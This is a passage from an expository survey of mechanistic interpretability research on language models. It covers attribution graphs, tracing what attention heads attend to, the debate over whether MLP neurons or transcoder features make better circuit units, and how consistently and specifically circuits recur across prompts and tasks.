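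The best test of the intermediate step was to swap the Texas features for California ones. The same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" produced a matching graph, with California in place of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues activated the California features from that graph in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from whichever state these features represent. Swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed stronger interventions. *ADAG* (2026) found groups with similar roles in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering the group for the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas".

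Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was guaranteed, however. When researchers change a cross-layer feature, they fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers at values computed in advance. Any feature that reads the stream within this range has to respond as the graph predicts, because the graph's edges come from the same weights. The effects further downstream, especially on the answer, are the informative results. Lindsey and colleagues also used strong interventions, setting features to negative multiples of their original strength, because setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change an answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that zero isn't enough because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

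### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt, and that even these graphs covered only a small part of what the model did.

Sometimes a graph can't explain a behavior because error nodes account for too much of it. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the important nodes on the scrambled words were errors. Error nodes have no inputs, so researchers could not trace why Haiku refused. In other cases, the explanation depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of active features leaves them out when their suppression matters, unless the researcher already knows to add them.

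Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. Researchers can compensate by grouping features into supernodes by hand, but the grouping is subjective and may have to change with every prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

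A good description of a feature does not settle its role either. In May 2026, Anthropic reported two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to green in code and promoted words for green, but only the first changed the answer when suppressed, to "Red". It had this effect because it led to features for naming colours. The second led to features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green. Edges can therefore correct a label that was based only on examples.

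For a more systematic check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also disturbed the original and local replacement models in the same way and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are better evidence for single steps than for long chains.

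Goodfire's replication used a task that other researchers had already explained with MLP neurons. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and the known neurons promote years after the one given and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found transcoder features for large numbers without a manual search, but these explained the task less cleanly than the neurons did. One of the most influential features promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, which resembles an entry in a lookup table more than a general rule. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, so averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Still, replacing neurons with features doesn't automatically improve an explanation when the neurons already explain the behaviour well.

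### What happens to attention heads

In an attribution graph, attention heads are part of the edges rather than nodes. Each edge adds up the contributions of every head, or chain of heads, that connects its two ends. In the numerical example above, two heads carried information from s to t, but the graph would show only an edge of weight 1.0.

Their attention patterns are also fixed in advance. A graph can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the source token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out any influence that features have on the attention patterns.

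This hardly matters for the Dallas prompt, but it removes the whole explanation for "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that features for "Sally" at the earlier token raise the logit of "Sally", so the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred before. An induction head would attend to that token because "Aunt" preceded it, but the graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the result might count as a step backwards, since older work on heads had explained such cases.

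The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. If Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and 1945 is option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show why the model attended to that option.

### Tracing why a head attends

One response is to train dictionaries on the attention layers too. Marks and colleagues did so, as did Kissane and colleagues in their study of GPT-2. The output of an attention layer is a sum over heads and earlier tokens, so the input to a feature in a dictionary trained on that output splits into the same parts. This split identifies which heads produced the feature and which tokens they drew on, but it takes the attention pattern as given.

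Low-rank sparse attention, a method from He and colleagues, replaces the attention layer with the thousands of simpler, single-direction heads mentioned earlier. Only the most active of these heads contribute at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads per layer became about 32,000, with 128 active at a time. On the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads bring the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions.

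These small heads were about as interpretable as SAE features in automated tests on Pythia-160M. Each head does one narrow job, so its attention pattern is easier to interpret than one that mixes several jobs. But He and colleagues simplified only what the heads copy. Reducing the dimensions available for matching queries with keys made the replacement much worse, so groups of heads share a full-sized set of query and key weights. The decision about where to attend may depend on several dimensions at once.

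Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain that decision using features. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a dot product between a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of the stream. If an SAE describes the stream at both tokens as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum over i and j of f_i × g_j × (v_i · W_QK v_j) + terms for offsets and errors

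Here f_i is the strength of feature i at the token the head attends from, g_j is the strength of feature j at the token it might attend to, the v's are the features' directions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With 50 active features at each token, there are 2,500 feature pairs to rank for every head and every pair of tokens.

Researchers also need to know which heads matter for an edge. If two features are five layers apart and each layer has 20 heads, information can pass through any one head or skip the layer, which gives 21⁵ routes, or about four million, not counting the different tokens it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues therefore train SAEs on the stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head. This loses the main advantage of transcoders, because the links through MLP blocks are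 nonlinear again and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

The method recovers the missing explanation for "Aunt Sally". At the first "Sally", heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads copy over the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because its features mark it as a name, and specifically as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed only the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to do this in 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

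For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to a feature that marks correct answers. Suppressing this feature at option B and adding it at A or C switched the model's answer to the option where it was added. How the model computes the feature remains partly unknown, because error nodes obscured the inputs it receives from other tokens.

In another case, the choice of head carried information that the features did not. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive input from fairly general features at "banana", with no clear difference that would explain the opposite answers. But some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others attend to it when the colour doesn't. Replacing yellow with red in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer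 to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph that merges all heads into its edges would not show this mechanism, so Kamath and colleagues label each edge with the heads that carry it.

The method explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern. The softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored poorly, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Many current models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which affects the scores but does not appear in the residual stream's features.

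Two other approaches are meant to make the patterns simpler to begin with. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable subspaces, so that a high score corresponds to a match within one of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. The retrained model's attribution graphs should have fewer attention links to explain, but that model may not compute its answers the same way as the original.

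## The case for returning to neurons

Researchers adopted dictionary features as nodes largely because they thought MLP neurons were too polysemantic to use. The comparison by Marks and colleagues seemed to confirm this, but they counted coordinates of the residual stream and of the blocks' outputs as neurons. In 2026, several teams tested MLP neurons themselves, and some concluded that researchers had given up on them too early.

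### Activations instead of outputs

An MLP block's neuron activations have a privileged basis, while its output does not. Arora and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For each of four sentence types, they scored nodes on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output coordinates, which fits the argument from rotation. A neuron writes along a direction that is usually nonzero in every output coordinate, so describing one neuron's contribution can take thousands of coordinates.

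SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons until Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method as well. They replaced integrated gradients, the averaged gradient that Marks and colleagues had used, with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, fixing the rescaling factor, gate or attention weight at its value on the given input. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, RelP also halves the gradient. If an activation is the product of 2 and 3, multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with the full 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients credits each with 3, which gives the correct total of 6.

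With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This total counts a neuron separately at each token, and the model has about 460,000 neurons per token. SAE circuits of similar quality were no smaller, even though they could include error nodes. RelP only selects the circuit, and the ablations that test it use the original model.

Agreement is a simple task, but its circuits are still hard to read. When the researchers also pruned the connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to hold faithfulness above 80 percent.

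A second experiment repeated the Dallas study with a version of the question suited to a chat model. Attribution selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written earlier. These 23 fell into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude Haiku 3.5, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

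Finding the same steps in another model, with different units, makes it more likely that the steps are real. The explanation is incomplete, because the six groups leave out 234 of the selected neurons. Some of the 23 neurons in the groups also fit loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". ADAG, a later system from Arora's team, automates the grouping.

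### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoder features give similar circuits, some of them may be the same thing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing their weights. They first had to deal with a complication in recent models, whose neurons are gated. The activation of such a neuron is

a = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are the dot products of the stream with the neuron's two reading vectors, called gate and up. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative. For large g, the activation is therefore roughly

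g × u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when the stream points along the sum of the two reading vectors and strongly negative when it points along their difference. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. A negative activation makes the neuron write the reverse of its usual vector. Each neuron has two nearly perpendicular reading directions with opposite effects, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two features. Anyone who collected the inputs with the largest activations of either sign would mix the two features and could mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one.

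A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In most of the 13 open transcoders examined, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, such features form a separate cluster, so the exact threshold makes little difference.

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they make up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. They account for 57.9 percent of all feature activations in those layers of the smaller model and 82.8 percent in the larger one. For all but one of the transcoders, they also make up at least 40 percent of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

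Dictionaries differ from one random seed to the next, but in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder features that appear in two training runs are disproportionately neuron features:

| Dictionary size | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 7,600 (94%) | 2,200 (9%) |
| 256,000 | 12,600 (89%) | 7,800 (3%) |
| 1 million | 10,500 (91%) | 11,500 (1%) |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the MLP. That claim is too strong for the data in the last row, since more than half of the recurring features in the largest dictionary match no neuron. The share of activations that neuron features account for also depends on the dictionary. In these transcoders, it is 25 percent at the smallest size and 13 percent at the largest, far less than in the published transcoders for Gemma.

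Another test compares how the transcoder and the MLP block respond to small changes in their input. Circuits depend on these responses, which determine how strongly one node influences the next. Neuron features account for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the block, while other features match the block's responses poorly. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the block's responses at least as well as the full transcoder did.

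### Where learned features do better

A neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, because it leaves out many of the neuron's weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well one can distinguish the examples that activate a unit from those that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range of activations. The researchers found that a neuron's weaker activations form several clusters, each of them coherent, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

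Transcoders also have a clear advantage for word pairs. Across 113 standard classification tasks, probes that used a few neurons matched or beat probes that used transcoder features, for all eight transcoders tested. The exceptions were tasks about particular two-word phrases, so the researchers tried 1,500 more phrases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did. The average score of 0.988 out of 1 for individual neurons on these phrases was therefore misleading, in the same way as the score of the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia.

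The results were better for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many more neurons without using them all on every token. The strongest activation of its best neuron matched the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases, so having more neurons seems to allow individual neurons to be more specific.

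Neuron features are rare in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations starts near zero and rises past half around the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would agree with evidence from Pythia that superposition is concentrated in early layers. They recommend considering transcoders for early layers and for very specific features.

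### The thresholded-neuron baseline

These findings seem to conflict with a result from *Circuit Tracing*. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. With the same number of active units, the neurons did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing the MLP's output and at replacing it when the model ran.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this on Gemma 3 4B. The thresholded output was so far off that a constant guess, the average output, would have been closer. They then trained a single matrix to correct the thresholded output. To measure the effect on predictions, they used the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the next token:

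KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

KL divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. With the correction, neurons produced a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the output much less accurately. The same pattern appeared in other models. Part of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on predictions.

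The comparison slightly favors neurons, because the matrix was trained directly for low KL divergence, while standard transcoders are trained only to match the MLP's output. With 10 to 100 active units, attribution graphs made from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than graphs made from neurons, though graphs made from other transcoders did not.

The 2025 result is correct for raw thresholded neurons, but it doesn't settle whether neurons make good nodes in a circuit. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their tracing method with neurons in place of transcoder features. Thresholding keeps the most active neurons, which must together reproduce everything the block does. Tracing can keep far fewer because it selects only those that affect one answer.

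### Rereading the cat and car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the cat and car neuron, which their 2020 paper made famous. His working hypothesis is that most apparent polysemanticity comes from poor tools, poor training and a kind of growth he calls recursive generalization.

On his new reading, the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V description therefore covers inputs that a cat-and-car description would get wrong. It less obviously explains the furry legs that appeared when researchers optimised images to activate the neuron. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability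 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

Cammarata also disputes the circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to store car information in dog neurons. He says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, so the network isn't using it to store anything. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

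His more informative experiment changes the network. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He trained versions with the same size and training data but with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and he judged 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Because the number of neurons stayed the same, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for specific cars, but he found no sign that their neurons responded to unrelated things.

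This is good evidence about one image classifier, though it relies on his own judgement of what is interpretable. A language model has to handle many more rare names, phrases and facts, and these are the features that should share neurons under the superposition hypothesis.

For language models, the main idea is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would combine meanings whose only connection is that they rarely occur together. Recursive generalization links each new meaning to an earlier one, but after several steps the first and last may look just as unrelated. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires following the neuron through training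 or finding a link that someone else can check. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes an example of such a link. A neuron that mostly responded to "pr" was also active on encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain words with "pr" when decoded.

### What "one main job" allows

The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, the same split that Shabalin and Piotrowski use. Its most widely reported estimate is that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90 percent of these poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

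Cammarata counts a pole as having one main job even if it also responds weakly to related things. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, and another responds to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to him. The result depends on the cut-off for weak activations, the depth of the layer and judgments about what belongs together, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata acknowledges this, calls the audits preliminary and considers the exact figure unimportant. He included it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

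Earlier studies had produced far lower figures. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable in 2023, and the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0. But these results differ from the new one in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Unit | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Whole neuron | Most generous of the project's automated measures |
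| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer | Whole neuron | One rater, examples from all activation levels |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One sign of a neuron | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

As thezvi notes, the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-2 XL allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, now using modern AI tools, judged about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons to have one main meaning. Because the model is the same, newer architectures can't explain this increase. Better tools and a more permissive standard could both have contributed, but the two figures don't show how much each did.

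Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-authored several of the studies described earlier, thinks the standard is too loose and that some of the examples still look polysemantic. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because researchers could label most neurons and still know little about how they work together.

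### Testing the descriptions

A description that lets someone predict a neuron's behaviour is better evidence than a judgement that the neuron has a single function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. However, the judge only had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject.

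In a harder test, based on simulation, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions captured more than a list of known examples.

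Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into modes, based on which earlier neurons cause them and how later neurons use them, so they also avoid asking whether the neuron's inputs seem related. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions of neurons work best for activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where they also find most of a neuron's influence.

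A neuron's output can be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for the fourth Gospel's author (John). It adds "John" in both cases. Using the Jacobian lens to read neurons' outputs, they estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. The lens mostly finds concepts that match single words, so the estimate could miss other kinds of contributions.

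All these tests depend on which text the researchers use. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this is a serious limit, because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. Gurnee and colleagues had similarly warned about rare second meanings. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

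### How many neurons a prediction needs

Readable neurons would be of limited use if every prediction depended on too many of them. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero at every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This left 320 of the 4,096 neurons per layer in the experts the router chose. They did not change the shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons once the shared expert is included.

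inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
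| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. These figures are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve the difference between two logits, with the other neurons held at their averages. The larger numbers are needed to preserve predictions on text in general, with the other neurons set to zero. The figures don't measure whether a neuron has one main job, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that.

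### Groups of neurons that recur

A list of 200 neurons for one task would be easier to use if the same groups turned up in many tasks. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the predicted token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies. They then used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into thousands of tightly connected groups, or communities.

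They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. To explain a prediction within a set of layers, a community had to meet three conditions. Removing it had to change the prediction substantially, removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers had to do the same, and keeping the community while removing the other neurons had to leave the prediction almost unchanged. In every test, they left in place a few neurons that are important on more than 20 percent of prompts.

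One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", the changes to the prediction were as follows:

| Removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All neurons except four that always stay | 3.15 |
| All neurons except those four and the six | 0.053 |

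The neurons in this community can largely replace one another. On prompts that had passed the tests, the researchers kept only the community and the four permanent neurons in these layers. Removing any one of the community's six neurons then did almost no damage, and the strongest neuron recovered most of the effect without the other five, lowering the average KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Removing neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them was important, much as ablating only the name movers in GPT-2 would have hidden their role. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

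Communities of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 percent of the test prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. A single community explained at least 12 layers' contributions on 3.3 percent of the prompts. Even on the prompts they cover, the communities explain only part of the computation. Of the communities that a language model classified, 42.3 percent were classified as common phrases and 3.7 percent as retrieval and computation.

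Shilov and colleagues caution that their method could miss many groups, because it considers only the last token of each prompt and each division of the network puts a neuron in just one group. They suggest that models may have small sets of neurons dedicated to frequent tasks that need exact answers, such as grammatical agreement, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the agreement task that Arora and colleagues used was well suited to explanation by neurons.

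### What remains of the argument against neurons

The argument from superposition was that models represent more features than they have neurons, that the features' directions overlap, and that single neurons are therefore misleading. The new work mainly weakens the last claim. Arora and colleagues show that neurons can form small, faithful circuits, and Shilov and colleagues find groups of neurons that do the same job across many prompts. Neither result requires each neuron to have one meaning. Work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues goes further, suggesting that most neurons have a short, useful description when strongly active. A neuron can still mislead anyone who relies on it to detect a particular phrase or who interprets its weaker activations.

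Cammarata's alternative explanation of both classic examples weakens the evidence for overlapping directions in InceptionV1. It doesn't account for the three neurons in Pythia that jointly identify "social security". Transcoders also detect word pairs that no single neuron detects, and some of their recurring features match no neuron. Both findings are further evidence that some features are spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore challenge the idea that most of what a transcoder learns is new, but they don't rule out superposition.

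None of the studies counts a model's features, so the first premise is still plausible but unproven. Transcoders with 256,000 features had a match for 93 percent of the neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, but this doesn't rule out features that match no neuron. The broader neurons in Cammarata's small image networks suggest that a model with too few neurons may merge related features instead of packing in unrelated ones. They don't show whether language models do the same with rare names and phrases.

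The case for neurons also doesn't extend to other components. The hundredfold difference that Arora and colleagues found counts against using the coordinates of an MLP block's output, and the residual stream lacks a privileged basis for the same reason. Their tests of neuron circuits leave the attention heads running, and Shilov and colleagues intervene only on MLP neurons. To explain a prediction fully, we would still need some unit besides neurons to describe how information moves between tokens.

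## What each level gains and loses

Faithfulness and completeness measure how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour, but not whether the model uses the same units on every prompt or whether those units matter more for this behaviour than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested these last two properties across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks changed little from prompt to prompt, but removing them damaged unrelated tasks almost as much as their own. Circuits made of neurons mattered mainly for their own task, though most of the neurons in a circuit differed between prompts.

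### Recurring units and task-specific units

Li and Subramani scored every node on 1,000 prompts per task, using heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes in one version and MLP neurons in another. They compared two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG (a version of integrated gradients). The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, choosing the right name, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The models were from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters.

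The circuit for a single prompt contained the top 10 percent of nodes, and the task circuit contained every node that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the share of a single-prompt circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over prompts. Suppose four prompts give the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, F, G}. Only A and B appear in at least half, so they form the task circuit. They make up two-thirds of each of the first three circuits and one-third of the last, so reuse is 0.58.

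To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a task's circuit to zero and recorded how much accuracy fell on 200 new prompts. They then removed the circuits of the other five tasks and measured accuracy on the same prompts. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 50 on average, the specificity gap is 30 points.

For heads and blocks, median reuse was 88.6 percent with EAP-IG and 78.4 percent with RelP, but the average specificity gaps were only 0.7 and 5.4 points, respectively. For neurons, median reuse was 3.9 percent with EAP-IG and 4.5 percent with RelP, and the average gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

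The figures for heads and blocks depend heavily on the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so a single-prompt circuit can contain 24 nodes. With EAP-IG, an average of 20 to 24 of those nodes were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 20 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 14, so even circuits for unrelated tasks were bound to have many nodes in common.

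The low reuse of neurons partly reflects how many of them each circuit includes. Ten percent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in a larger model. Neurons far down the ranking probably have small effects, so their order could easily change from one prompt to the next. Reuse was still well below that of heads and blocks when only the top 1 percent of neurons were kept, but that is still about 2,400 neurons.

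The few neurons that recurred were important. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit had 2,242 neurons, about 1 percent of the total. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on the colour and science questions by 55 to 72 percent. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 percent. Reuse of a few percent is therefore compatible with a small group of neurons mattering on most prompts.

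### Why features recur so little

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features, but only on Gemma 2 2B, for which other researchers had published dictionaries for every layer. The results resembled those for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3 percent of a task's original accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons.

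The average feature circuit had 226 members, a tenth as many as the neuron circuit, yet removing it did similar damage. The feature circuits were smaller partly because Li and Subramani scored only features whose activation differed between a prompt and an altered version of it, and took 10 percent of those rather than 10 percent of the dictionary. The features also came from the residual stream, so a single feature can contain what many neurons and heads have written there.

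The task of choosing a name suggests a reason for the low reuse. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing the top features for each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A feature for "Mary" can't help when the answer is "John", but a name mover head works in both cases because it copies whichever name it attends to. We should therefore expect some of the instability if features hold the values in a computation and heads operate on them.

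### Shared machinery or coarse units

Overlap between the circuits for different tasks isn't necessarily a flaw, since training may produce general-purpose parts, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium that found that 78 percent of the heads in the circuit for choosing a name also served a task about coloured objects, and presented the overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm.

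Comparing neuron circuits across tasks tests this explanation for MLP blocks. If two tasks used a block for the same purpose, they should use many of the same neurons in it. But the circuits for different tasks had almost no neurons in common, except for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. Addition and science questions therefore seem to use mostly different neurons in the same blocks, and much of the apparent sharing comes from treating a whole MLP block as one unit.

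Heads may be different. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 heads and blocks belonged to all six task circuits, but only three of these were heads. One attended 7.9 times as much to the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the current task, which looks like a general-purpose operation. Addition also had important heads and blocks of its own. Removing those that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

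### Two methods, two circuits

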